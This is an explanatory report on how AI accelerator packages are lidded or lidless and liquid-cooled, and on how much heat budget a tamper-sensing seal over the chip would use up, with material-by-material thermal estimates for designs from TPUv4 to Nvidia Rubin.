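# Lidless AI accelerator packages, direct liquid cooling and the difficulty of sealing the chip against tampering

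## How an AI accelerator is packaged and cooled, and why anyone would seal it

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized in the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and data centers install them by the thousand. Nvidia's B200 draws up to 1,200 watts, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). The later Rubin generation draws up to 2,400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*. The Rubin figure is roughly what a kettle draws, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that must leave through a piece of silicon a few centimeters wide.

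Some manufacturers leave off the metal lid that traditionally covers the silicon, so that the cooler presses almost directly on the chip and removes heat more easily. Some lawmakers and researchers also want accelerators that nobody can secretly open and alter, which requires some kind of seal around the silicon. Whether an accelerator can have both lidless cooling and a seal depends mostly on how its layers fit together.

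### From the circuit board to the coolant

The working parts of an AI accelerator are its dies, single pieces of silicon that carry circuits. An accelerator has one or more compute dies and, beside them, several stacks of memory dies known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The dies and the substrate that connects them to the circuit board make up the package.

*ATMPlace* (2025), a software framework for placing the dies in such a package, models the layers under them. An organic substrate lies at the bottom. Solder bumps join it to an interposer, a slab of silicon that has vertical connections running through it and also links the dies to one another. Much smaller bumps join the interposer to the dies, and epoxy fills the gaps. The dies lie face down, with their circuits toward the bumps and the plain back of the silicon facing up. Power and data come in from below, so the cooler goes on top.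 A little heat escapes downward through the copper in the substrate, but far too little to cool a chip that uses this much power.

In a package with a lid, heat passes through four layers between the silicon die and the coolant. The first is a thermal interface material (TIM), a paste, pad, phase-change film or metal that fills the microscopic gap between two surfaces so that heat can cross. The second is the lid, a metal cover also called an integrated heat spreader. The third is another layer of TIM, and the fourth is the cold plate, a metal block with fine internal channels through which coolant flows. A lidless package omits the lid and the second layer of TIM, so only one layer of TIM separates the die from the cold plate.

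The interface layers have a large effect on cooling. Engineers compare them by area thermal resistance, the temperature drop across a layer for each watt flowing through a square millimeter of it, in mm²K/W. *High Efficiency Polymer based Direct Multi-jet Impingement Cooling Solution* (2023) identifies the thermal interface material (TIM) as the major bottleneck in conventional cooling of multi-die packages. It also cites a range of 2 to 20 mm²K/W for the contact between TIM and heat sink alone, depending on how well the material conforms to the surface. Bizo (2025), in *Integrated cold plates will help realize free cooling*, treats the resistance of the two TIM layers and the lid as fixed, because cold plates have improved a lot but a better one doesn't change the layers underneath it.

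### What the lid is for

Taking the lid off removes one layer of metal and one layer of TIM, but it also has some drawbacks because the lid does several jobs.

One of the lid's jobs is to spread heat sideways, so that the heat crosses the upper interface over an area larger than the die. Electronics Cooling's *Lidded Versus Bare Die Flip Chip Package Impact on Thermal Performance* (2012) reports measurements on lidded and exposed-die packages, each with a die 18 mm across, under three different heat sinks. With the two heat sinks that spread heat well, the exposed die had the lower thermal resistance between silicon and heat sink. With the third, which had a thin aluminum base, the lidded package did better despite its extra interface. In the accompanying simulations, the lidded package did better only when the thermal resistance of the layer between package and heat sink exceeded about 45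 mm²K/W.

Those packages are small for a modern accelerator, and the same simulations show that the lid's advantage shrinks as the die grows. But the exposed die was more sensitive than the lidded one to whatever lay between it and the heat sink. This makes it harder to add a tamper layer there, a film, mesh or coating that reveals an intrusion or triggers a response when damaged.

The lid also keeps the package flat. Silicon and substrate expand by different amounts as they warm, so a large package bends, which makes it hard to solder or press evenly against a cooler. A lid glued to the substrate resists the bending. Lidless packages usually have a stiffener ring instead, a metal frame around the edge. The attachment can also provide electrical grounding or shielding, according to *Lid and Stiffener Attach Adhesives*, a product page from Henkel, which makes the glue for both.

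The lid also protects the silicon, which is brittle. Tom's Hardware reports that a Rubin package without its lid would be considerably more prone to cracking in the small bridges that connect its two compute dies, and that some GPUs of the older Hopper generation cracked under certain liquid coolers. It is also harder for a cooler to press evenly on several exposed dies than on one flat metal lid.

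The cold plate for a lidless package therefore has to meet more requirements. AMD's *Lidless Flip-Chip Packages* (2025), part of a data sheet for the company's radiation-tolerant chips, explains that the cooler needs a raised island on its underside that reaches inside the stiffener ring to touch the die. Capacitors only slightly shorter than the die may sit around it, and they must not touch anything that conducts electricity. That restriction would also apply to a conductive security mesh draped over the dies.

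An ordinary lid is a weak security measure. It is a physical barrier between an intruder and the silicon, but it is only a piece of metal glued in place, with no sensor in it.

### Air, cold plates and tanks

The oldest way to cool a server is with fans that push cold air through a finned metal heat sink on the chip package. Air cooling takes a lot of room. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists an eight-GPU Nvidia B300 system that is eight rack units tall when air-cooled and four when liquid-cooled. Air cooling is also loud. Parker (2026) puts the noise in a traditional data center at 85 decibels or more in the Nvidia blog post *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The bulk is the bigger problem for AI, because tightly packed accelerators can use shorter cables, which cost less and carry data with less delay.

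Direct-to-chip liquid cooling replaces the heat sink with a cold plate. The coolant runs through channels inside the plate and normally never touches the chip. According to Parker, Nvidia's Rubin systems use a closed loop of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, and the servers have no fans. Many installations still rely partly on air. GSI's *Data Center Liquid Cooling*, a set of notes from the German research center, reports that direct-to-chip cooling captures 50 to 80 percent of the heat and air removes the rest.

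Water-fed cold plates are the most common form of liquid cooling, according to Bizo, who says parts of the industry have agreed to aim for a flow rate of 1.2 to 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt. A two-kilowatt accelerator would thus need about 2.4 to 3 liters a minute, piped to its cold plate. In cramped servers, one line often feeds two or more plates in series. ACHR News' *Comparing Liquid Cooling Options for Data Centers* warns that servicing equipment with cold plates is more intricate than servicing air-cooled machines and may require special training and tools.

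Immersion cooling removes the cold plate and submerges the whole server in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. The tanks are heavy, and Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Immersion and Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling?* describes maintenance that involves cranes and long downtimes, with fluorinated vapor escaping each time someone opens the tank. Cold plates are the main cooling method for large AI systems, and they also make sealing the most awkward.

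### Why anyone would want a seal

Much of what can be verified about an accelerator depends on secrets stored inside it. Nvidia fuses an identity key into each recent data-center GPU, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how circuitry on the die uses the key to establish that the GPU is genuine and its firmware trustworthy. Proposals for tracking exported chips rely on such keys. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. One option in the draft is a signal from the GPU itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's definition of a security mechanism, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also includes physical mechanisms. But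 a signed reply does not establish the chip's location if the owner has extracted the key and put it in a decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia's protections were not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which the owner has.

One reason to seal an accelerator is to enforce rules on how it is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that could verify, or even limit, what the AI chip does. Both would sit inside a secure enclosure, because otherwise the owner could bypass the second processor. Another reason is to prevent theft of the models running on the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect those models even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

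What a seal has to do depends on who is trying to get in and what happens afterwards. A tamper-evident seal is meant to undergo an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe, according to the reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence*, which adds that engineers tend to treat "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration. A tamper-responsive seal senses the intrusion as it happens and triggers a reaction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes reactions ranging from erasing secrets to permanent self-destruction. Thales already sells a mild version in its hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that store cryptographic keys. According to the company's manual *Tamper Events*, the module halts if someone opens the chassis, and also decommissions itself if the operator has chosen that policy.

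Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what an owner has already done with a set of accelerators, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of them unnoticed. But it fails against an owner who no longer cares about being caught, so enforcing a promise about future use requires a seal that disables the accelerator before an intruder can get around the rules. Such a seal probably needs a battery to detect tampering when the power is off, and it must almost never raise a false alarm, since each one could destroy a working accelerator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware, by analogy with the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Tamper evidence seems the more realistic aim for accelerators in data centers that inspectors can visit,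 although it does not by itself solve the problem of heat.

### Three places to put it

An accelerator is hard to seal because its heat leaves through the top of the dies, the surface a seal would most need to cover. Removing the cooler from a lidless package exposes the back of the silicon to an intruder's instruments. Petrie and Aarne describe two options. The protective boundary can run between the chip and the cooler, in which case it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or it can enclose both, in which case the heat still has to get out through it somewhere. With cold plates, it helps to split the second option in two, because a seal at the edge of the plate and a box around the whole server pose different problems.

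A tamper layer over the dies lies directly against the silicon it protects, so an intruder coming from above has to go through it. It also sits in the path of one to two kilowatts of heat. A lidded package offers some choice about where to put such a layer, including under the lid, but a lidless package has only a single thin gap, which the thermal interface material (TIM) already fills.

A seal could run around the joint between the package and the cold plate, tying the plate to the stiffener ring or the circuit board. Hardly any heat needs to cross this seal, so it can be thick and conduct heat poorly. The cold plate then forms the top of the enclosure, and someone could cut down through it without disturbing the seal, unless the plate itself contains a sensor. A technician who removes the plate for an ordinary repair also breaks the seal, as a thief would.

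The security boundary can enclose a unit larger than the chip package, such as a whole circuit board, a server tray, a rack or, at the extreme, a building. The cold plates and most of the hoses are inside it, and the package stays as its manufacturer designed it. Coolant still has to pass in and out, or at least transfer its heat at the boundary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the requirement as removing the heat without weakening the security boundary. The fast data links between accelerators also have to cross the boundary.

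Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, since they don't have to fit a particular accelerator as closely. However, one successful break-in exposes every accelerator inside, and a larger enclosure holds more parts that can fail. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and a seal around it would have to be removed whenever one of them needed replacing. They suggest instead installing more accelerators than the system needs and leaving failed ones in place.

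## Which accelerators ship without a lid

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI accelerators it designs for its own data centers, are the best-documented case of a switch from lidded to lidless packages. *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025), a set of conference slides by two Google engineers, describes the change.

The second generation, TPUv2, used air cooling. Jouppi, another Google engineer, explains in a separate set of slides that the chip drew less power and that air cooling got it into service sooner. TPUv3, which Google announced in 2018, was the first to use water. Its thermal design power, the heat its cooling must be able to remove, was 1.6 times that of TPUv2, and its clock ran 30 percent faster. Liquid cooling also let Google deploy the chips twice as densely. The pumps needed less than 5 percent of the power that fans would have used.

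TPUv3 still had a lid. According to Jouppi, most of the team was busy getting TPUv2 running, so the engineers could make only limited changes to TPUv3's logic. That may also be why they kept the lid, although that explanation isn't in the slides.

Google removed the lid with TPUv4, announced in 2020. The new cold plate has a pedestal that touches the bare die, like the raised island that AMD's data sheet specifies for lidless packages. Padilla and Iyengar write that Google removed the lid so that heat would pass more easily from the chip to the cold plate.

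The plumbing changed in the same generation. In a TPUv3 server, coolant flows through one cold plate after another, so the last chip gets coolant already warmed by the others, and the engineers had to design for that chip. In a TPUv4 server, the plates are connected in parallel, and a valve adjusts the flow. The slides give no separate figure for how much removing the lid helped.

Google's liquid-cooled fleet had reached about one gigawatt by 2024, and Padilla and Iyengar report that its uptime has consistently been 99.999 percent since 2020. Those figures cover lidded and lidless chips together, and uptime is a poor measure of how many dies crack before a server goes into operation. Still, a large operator has evidently managed to use bare-die cooling for years. It may help that Google designs the chip and the cold plate and runs the building, which makes careful handling easier to enforce.

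It is less clear whether later TPUs kept the bare die. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025) describes the racks for Ironwood, the seventh generation, down to the drip pan and coolant manifolds. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes liquid-cooled trays of four eighth-generation TPUs. Neither mentions a lid. The ServeTheHome article reports a rule of thumb from Google's talk that wear on a chip roughly doubles for every 10 to 15 °C rise in temperature. That is a good reason to keep the silicon close to the coolant, but it doesn't prove that the die is bare, since TPUv3 and Nvidia's newest accelerators combine water cooling with a lid.

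### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations

It is surprisingly hard to establish whether the H100, the best-known GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, ships with a lid. *Liquid Cooling for NVIDIA GPUs*, a product page from the cold-plate maker JetCool, advertises cooling "directly at the processor lid", which taken literally means the H100 has one. But the phrase is marketing copy for JetCool's Hopper and Blackwell plates in general, including one for the 600-watt RTX PRO 6000, and may not refer to any particular package.

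Tom's Hardware, however, mentions Hopper GPUs that cracked under certain liquid coolers while discussing the risks of running a GPU without its lid. A metal lid would have kept the cooler off the silicon, so the H100 is more likely to be lidless than not, although neither source says so outright.

JetCool also claims that an H100 can run at full performance with coolant as warm as 60 °C. If that is right, an operator could run a GPU of this class with colder coolant to make up for an extra layer between the die and the cold plate.

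The evidence on the Blackwell generation is much better. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) states that the B200 and B300 packages have a lid and no separate stiffener ring. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, rather than Nvidia, but it is specific about how the packages are built.

If the H100 is lidless, Nvidia moved in the opposite direction to Google. The reason may be how the package is built. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) examines a B200 from a Supermicro server. The package contains eight stacks of HBM and two compute dies, each close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. The B200 was Nvidia's first accelerator to use small silicon bridges instead of a single slab of silicon as the interposer. Rubin's similar bridges crack more easily without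 a lid, so a part that holds the whole package flat has become more valuable.

Blackwell also shows how much heat can pass through a lid. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Fully-Enabled Blackwell B200 GPUs Consume Up To 1200W* gives the H100 a power rating of 700 watts. It lists the B200 at about 1,000 watts in ordinary eight-GPU servers and 1,200 watts in the GB200, a module that combines two B200s with a CPU. TweakTown's *Frore Systems intros LiquidJet coldplates that cool 1400W NVIDIA GB300 AI GPUs* gives 1,400 watts for each GPU in the GB300, the later module that contains B300s. Nvidia thus doubled the power of the H100 with a metal lid and two layers of TIM between the silicon and the cold plate. Whether a given layer is workable at these powers depends on how much thermal resistance it adds.

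Chu and colleagues report that the compute trays of GB200 and GB300 systems use liquid for 85 percent of their cooling and air for the rest. The broker KGI (2025) had expected the GB300's trays to be entirely liquid-cooled.

None of these sources covers the lids of the A100, the Nvidia generation before Hopper, or of AMD's MI300 and MI350 series. AMD's data sheet for radiation-tolerant chips shows that it makes lidless packages, but those chips are a different product line. KGI expected AMD to use liquid cooling for its newer MI400 series, in racks of 72 GPUs, and Amazon to adopt it for some of its Trainium 2.5 and Trainium 3 chips after cooling Trainium 2 entirely with air. These forecasts cover how the chips will be cooled, not whether the silicon is bare.

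### Rubin's two-piece lid

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, also has a lid. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes a board that Nvidia displayed at a keynote, with two Rubin GPUs under large rectangular heat spreaders about the size of Blackwell's. Markings on the packages dated them to September 2025.

According to Chu and colleagues, the lid consists of two separate pieces, and Nvidia has added a stiffener ring around it. Designers usually choose either a lid or a stiffener ring, but this package has both.

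Accounts differ on Rubin's interface material. Tom's Hardware's article on the cold-plate maker Frore describes a graphene layer between the die and the lid. It also mentions liquid indium on gold-plated surfaces, but doesn't specify where. Chu and colleagues place the liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate, with gold on both faces to protect them from corrosion. Both accounts could be correct if Rubin has graphene under the lid and liquid metal on top of it. Pure indium melts at about 157 °C, far above the temperature of a working GPU, so the metal is presumably an alloy with a lower melting point.

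Semicorex's *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Fully Switch to Graphene Thermal Pads*, a blog post from a supplier, instead says that the standard Rubin uses graphene pads and that Nvidia keeps the liquid metal for the later and more powerful Rubin Ultra. The pads can be as thin as 0.1 millimeters and need no treatment against corrosion. The post also calls them electrically insulating, which is odd because graphene is a good conductor. This is the weakest of the three sources, but it may differ from the others because it describes a later version of the design.

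Nvidia seems to have revised the cooling late. DIGITIMES's *（獨家）NVIDIA AI伺服器架構散熱趨彈性 兩片式均熱片朝「可拆卸」方向設計* (2026), an exclusive from June, reports a last-minute change to the thermal design of Rubin servers and a move toward making the two-piece heat spreader detachable. If the lid is detachable, Rubin may ship with a lid and still run without one at some customers. Tom's Hardware reports that some cloud companies are exploring running it without the lid. They have a motive, since Frore Systems' *Chip to Chiller*, a white paper based on a thermal model, estimates that package design can change computing output per watt by up to 35 percent.

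A liquid metal interface conducts electricity and corrodes copper, so a copper tamper-sensing mesh above Rubin's lid would need insulation and a protective coating. A graphene pad would avoid the corrosion. With either material, the gap under the lid looks like a better place for the mesh, because technicians don't open it when they change a cold plate. A detachable lid would weaken that advantage.

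The power of a Rubin GPU depends on a limit set in software. Chu and colleagues give a maximum of 2,300 watts per GPU and a second default profile of 1,800 watts, and a customer can choose any limit up to the maximum on the same hardware. Tom's Hardware reports 2,400 watts, and Semicorex gives 1,800 to 2,000 for the standard version. The higher profile raises a whole rack's power by 20 percent but its performance by much less. If a tamper layer made the GPU harder to cool, an operator could lower its power, and performance would fall by a smaller percentage than power.

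Liquid removes all of the heat from a Rubin compute tray. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the trays have no fans or cables and use coolant at 45 °C. According to Chu and colleagues, one cold-plate module covers an entire board, including two GPUs, a CPU, memory modules and the parts that regulate power. The spacing of the plate's channels over the GPUs has shrunk from 150 to 100 micrometers, which gives the coolant more surface to draw heat from.

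The way Nvidia buys and fits these plates could make a seal around their edge more practical. Server makers used to attach the plate during final assembly, but for Rubin, a factory attaches it right after the board is complete. *Jentech* (Brown, 2026) adds that Nvidia has centralized the purchasing of cold plates and approved four suppliers. A seal between plate and board is easier to add when one company specifies both and one factory joins them. However, lifting this larger plate to reach a single part uncovers both GPUs.

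### Rubin Ultra

For Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version planned for 2027, the lid and the cold plate may become one part. In a microchannel lid, coolant flows through fine channels inside the lid itself, so the package needs no separate cold plate and no interface layer between lid and plate. Brown reports that Jentech, a longtime Taiwanese maker of heat spreaders for chipmakers, is developing such a lid with Nvidia and others. Jentech says the product shortens the path from hotspot to coolant in chips above 1,000 watts. In October 2025, KGI expected such cooling to arrive in 2027 for AI servers with chips above 3,000 watts.

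The alternative uses a vapor chamber, a flat, sealed metal shell with a little liquid inside. The liquid evaporates over the hottest parts of the chip and condenses in cooler areas, which spreads the heat better than solid metal does. Semicorex describes Rubin Ultra as having a gold-plated vapor chamber, liquid metal and a separate cold plate with microchannels. The choice was apparently still not settled on October 29, 2026, when *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compared 0.1-millimeter microchannels with vapor chambers.

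A technician could unplug the hoses from a microchannel lid without removing the lid, so a seal around its edge could survive a repair to the plumbing. A fault in the channels, however, would mean breaking the seal or replacing the entire package. With a vapor chamber, a technician can remove the cold plate without exposing the silicon. Drilling through the chamber would ruin it and make the GPU run noticeably hotter, which would be crude evidence of tampering, although an intruder with a spare chamber might be able to replace the damaged one.

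Rubin Ultra's power is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives around 3 kilowatts for a design with four compute dies, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reports that Nvidia has dropped that design over worries about manufacturing it. Semicorex's range of 2,500 to 2,850 watts may be for the replacement. The rack may also be late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to problems with a circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia's only response was "Our roadmap is intact."

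### How common lidless packages are

The table gives the power of each accelerator package where a source states it. The years are when each package was announced, except for Rubin Ultra, for which the table gives the planned launch year.

| Product | Year | Power | Lid | Cooling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv3 | 2018 | 1.6 times TPUv2 | Yes | Liquid, cold plates in series | Padilla and Iyengar |
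| Google TPUv4 | 2020 | Not stated | No | Liquid, cold plate with pedestal | Padilla and Iyengar |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 700 W | Probably not; sources conflict | Air or liquid | Wccftech; JetCool; Tom's Hardware |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 1,000–1,200 W | Yes | Air or liquid | Chu and colleagues; Wccftech |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | Up to 1,400 W | Yes | Air or liquid | Chu and colleagues; TweakTown |
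| Google Ironwood | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Liquid | Makhija |
| Google TPU 8t | 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Liquid | ServeTheHome |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 W; 2,400 W in one account | Yes, in two pieces, possibly detachable | Liquid | Chu and colleagues; Tom's Hardware; DIGITIMES |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 2,500 W to over 3,000 W | Microchannel lid or vapor chamber | Liquid | Semicorex; KGI; Lee |

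Nvidia ships the B200, the B300 and Rubin with lids, so the common statement that many data-center GPUs have no lid is out of date for its newest products. The H100 probably has no lid. TPUv4 is the only accelerator in the table whose maker plainly describes a bare die, and it isn't a GPU.

This helps seal designers a little, because the lids on Blackwell and Rubin cover a gap next to the silicon that ordinary maintenance doesn't disturb, and Nvidia already accepts that the lid makes cooling harder. Lidless packages are harder to seal, and a seal that works only under a lid would be useless on TPUv4 or on any Rubin GPU whose owner has removed the lid.

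## What a tamper layer would cost in degrees

Heat crosses a material only when one side is warmer than the other, so every layer between the transistors and the coolant makes the transistors hotter. The transistors have a maximum temperature, and the operator has usually set the coolant supply temperature for the whole data center. The temperature drops across all the layers can't add up to more than the difference between the two. A few published numbers are enough to estimate how much of that difference a tamper layer would take up.

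### The heat budget

The basic relation is short:

junction temperature = coolant inlet temperature + power × total thermal resistance

The junction temperature is the temperature of the transistors, and the total thermal resistance is how many degrees they heat up per watt. Tom's Hardware reports that the cold-plate maker Frore uses this equation in its white paper on cooling Rubin. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation in software that simulates entire data centers.

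Suppose a GPU like Rubin gives off 2,400 watts through about 1,600 mm² of compute silicon, roughly two dies of the largest printable size. The coolant enters at 45 °C, the highest temperature Parker gives for Nvidia's Rubin systems. Nvidia doesn't always publish its junction temperature limits, but Frore assumes 95 °C for Rubin. In *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, Ray, Karfakis and colleagues assume the same limit for a GPU modeled on the A100.

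The temperature can therefore rise by at most 50 °C between the incoming coolant and the transistors. Dividing by 2,400 watts gives a maximum total thermal resistance of 0.021 °C per watt. Materials are easier to compare per square millimeter. Each square millimeter of silicon gives off 1.5 watts, so the area thermal resistance of the whole path can be at most 50 ÷ 1.5, or about 33 mm²K/W.

A heat flux of 1.5 W/mm² is high but plausible. Ko and colleagues cite AI chips that reach 1.06 W/mm², and the server maker Wiwynn advertises a cold plate that removes up to 2.5 kilowatts at up to 1.25 W/mm². The temperature limit is more of a guess, and with a limit of 105 °C the budget would be 40 mm²K/W.

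An ordinary lidless assembly already uses about all of this budget. The cold plate takes the largest share. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) models accelerators with optical links, and its figure for a plate with microchannels corresponds to 14 mm²K/W, or 21 °C in this example. The heat must also cross the die, since the transistors are on the underside. The die in that model is 0.7 mm thick, which adds about 7 °C. The coolant also warms as it flows, and Parker says it leaves at roughly 55 °C, which takes up to another 10 °C from the budget for the silicon nearest the outlet. That leaves about 12 °C, or 8 mm²K/W, which is enough for one good layer of TIM.

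A demonstration by Frore points to nearly the same total. Wccftech's *Frore Systems Demos Liquidjet Coldplate With Up To 1950W TDP Cooling* describes a Rubin setup with two full-size dies that stayed at 80.5 °C with coolant entering at about 40 °C. If the setup was running at the full 1,950 watts, the path had a resistance of about 33 mm²K/W. At that resistance, the same assembly would reach 95 °C at 2,400 watts with 45 °C coolant, even without a tamper layer.

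Rubin nevertheless ships with a lid. Nvidia presumably compensates with very good interface materials or allows the silicon to get hotter than 95 °C. The true thermal resistance budget may therefore be somewhat larger than 33 mm²K/W, but it would have to be several times larger for ordinary plastic film to fit within it.

Area thermal resistance is a better measure here than degrees per watt, because a plate that draws heat from a larger area of silicon has a lower resistance in degrees per watt. Bizo puts a modern cold plate at around 0.02 °C per watt, which would use 48 of the 50 degrees at 2,400 watts, but Bizo's example is a load of 500 watts.

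### What each material costs

For a flat layer with heat flowing straight through it:

temperature drop = heat flux × thickness ÷ conductivity

Conductivity is in watts per meter per degree (W/mK). Dividing a layer's thickness in micrometers by its conductivity gives its area thermal resistance in mm²K/W.

The obvious way to make a tamper-sensing mesh is to print fine wires on a flexible plastic film. Flexible circuits usually use polyimide, which DuPont sells as Kapton. A common film thickness is 25 micrometers, about a third of the width of a human hair. With a thermal conductivity of 0.2 W/mK, the film has a thermal resistance of 125 mm²K/W. At a heat flux of 1.5 W/mm², the temperature drop across the film is almost 190 °C, nearly four times the drop allowed for the entire path.

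A GPU would slow down or shut off before it got that hot, so the last column of the table gives the power at which the example GPU would stay at 95 °C if the rest of the path already used all 33 mm²K/W. The H100 column uses a heat flux of 0.85 W/mm².

| Added layer | Conductivity (W/mK) | Area thermal resistance (mm²K/W) | Drop at 2,400 W | Drop on a 700 W H100 | Power the 2,400 W GPU could still use |
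|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 µm plain polyimide | 0.2 | 125 | 188 °C | 106 °C | 500 W |
| 25 µm of the best polyimide on sale | 0.8 | 31 | 47 °C | 26 °C | 1,240 W |
| 25 µm polyimide at a hoped-for 3 W/mK | 3 | 8 | 12 °C | 7 °C | 1,920 W |
| 1 µm silicon dioxide | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 °C | 0.6 °C | 2,350 W |
| 0.5 mm extra silicon | 120–148 | 3.4–4.2 | 5–6 °C | 3–4 °C | 2,130–2,180 W |
| One extra interface joint | – | 5–10 | 8–15 °C | 4–8 °C | 1,850–2,090 W |

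The value for plain polyimide is, if anything, optimistic. *Anisotropic Thermal Characterization of Suspended and Spin-Coated Polyimide Films* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of 0.17 to 0.21 W/mK through unfilled Kapton. A DuPont data sheet gives only 0.12 W/mK, which would raise the temperature drop above 300 °C. Heat travels through polyimide as vibrations, which the disordered polymer chains keep scattering, according to *Multifunctional Polyimide for Packaging and Thermal Management of Electronics*.

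A real mesh would also be thicker than one sheet. *Properties of selected structural and flat flexible cabling materials* (2018) describes a flexible-circuit laminate about 100 micrometers thick, with two layers of Kapton and two of adhesive. If the adhesive conducts heat about as well as the Kapton, the example GPU could use only about 150 watts under this laminate.

Manufacturers can make polyimide conduct heat better by mixing in ceramic particles. At 3 W/mK, a 25-micrometer film would add about 12 °C, which is a lot but conceivable. However, no one seems to sell a film nearly that conductive. According to DuPont's *Kapton® MT+*, the most conductive polyimide film on the market reaches 0.8 W/mK. That film would use up almost the entire 50 °C by itself.

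Research papers report thermal conductivities around 3 W/mK, but often for heat flowing along the film, which is no use here. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced Thermal Conductivity of Polyimide Composites with Boron Nitride Nanosheets*, reached 2.95 W/mK along the film but only 0.44 through it. *Synergistic Effects of Various Ceramic Fillers on Thermally Conductive Polyimide Composite Films* reports best values of 4.09 along the film and 0.72 through it. Commercial films have the same weakness. Chowdhury, Sun and Cahill (2025), in *Anisotropic Thermal Conductivity of Kapton Films, Composites, and Laminates*, found that polyimide conducts heat two to four times better along the film than through it, and measured 2.3 W/mK along Kapton MT+.

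The most promising laboratory result comes from adding metal to polyimide. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Synergistic Improvement in Thermal Conductivity of Polyimide Nanocomposite Films*, mixed in copper particles and nanowires coated with boron nitride and reported a conductivity of 4.32 W/mK, about 24 times that of plain polyimide. If the film conducts heat that well through its thickness, a 25-micrometer layer would add about 9 °C.

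Another option is a thinner polymer. Manufacturers can spread liquid polyimide over a spinning surface and cure it into a coating a few micrometers thick. Zhang and colleagues found that such coatings conduct heat through their thickness better than commercial films do. They also cite earlier work that measured about 0.25 W/mK in coatings 2 to 2.5 micrometers thick. At that conductivity, a 1-micrometer coating would add 6 °C and a 2-micrometer coating 12 °C. A polymer layer is therefore possible in principle, but not one that resembles an ordinary flexible circuit.

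Inorganic films are much easier to fit. Zhang and colleagues use a thermal conductivity of 1.38 W/mK for fused silica, a glass made of silicon dioxide. That is low compared with ceramics, but one micrometer of it adds only about 1 °C. Ten micrometers would add 11 °C, so the film has to be thin.

Other ceramics would leave more thermal margin. *Anisotropic Thermal Properties of Electrically Insulating Thin Films and Sheets* (Sripada, Davis and colleagues, 2026) lists thermal conductivities of at least 7 W/mK for crystalline aluminum oxide and at least 40 W/mK for aluminum nitride. Those values are for bulk material, and thin films often conduct less well. Boron nitride's conductivity is 300 to 600 W/mK along its crystal layers but only 2 to 5 W/mK across them, so its orientation matters a great deal.

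A tamper layer would raise the chip's temperature mainly because of the insulation around its sensing wires. Copper has a thermal conductivity of about 400 W/mK, so a wire 5 micrometers thick adds practically no thermal resistance.

Extra silicon is a plausible material for a tamper layer because it can carry circuits. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) uses a thermal conductivity of 148 W/mK for silicon, and at that value half a millimeter would add about 5 °C to the chip's temperature. Silicon conducts heat less well when hot, so 6 °C is probably closer for a working GPU.

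### The extra joint

The way the layer is attached can raise the chip's temperature more than the layer itself does. A manufacturer can deposit a film directly on the back of the die. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the boundary between a deposited layer of aluminum and the polyimide beneath it conducts 100 megawatts per square meter per degree. That is a resistance of 0.01 mm²K/W, which would add less than a fiftieth of a degree in the example.

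A separate sheet or plate has microscopic gaps on both sides, so it needs an additional layer of thermal interface material (TIM). Ray and colleagues model TIM that is 100 micrometers thick and conducts either 5 or 50 W/mK. Its resistance is then 20 or 2 mm²K/W, which would add 30 °C or 3 °C at the heat flux in the example. A good extra joint has a resistance of 5 to 10 mm²K/W and adds 8 to 15 °C, roughly ten times as much as a micrometer of glass.

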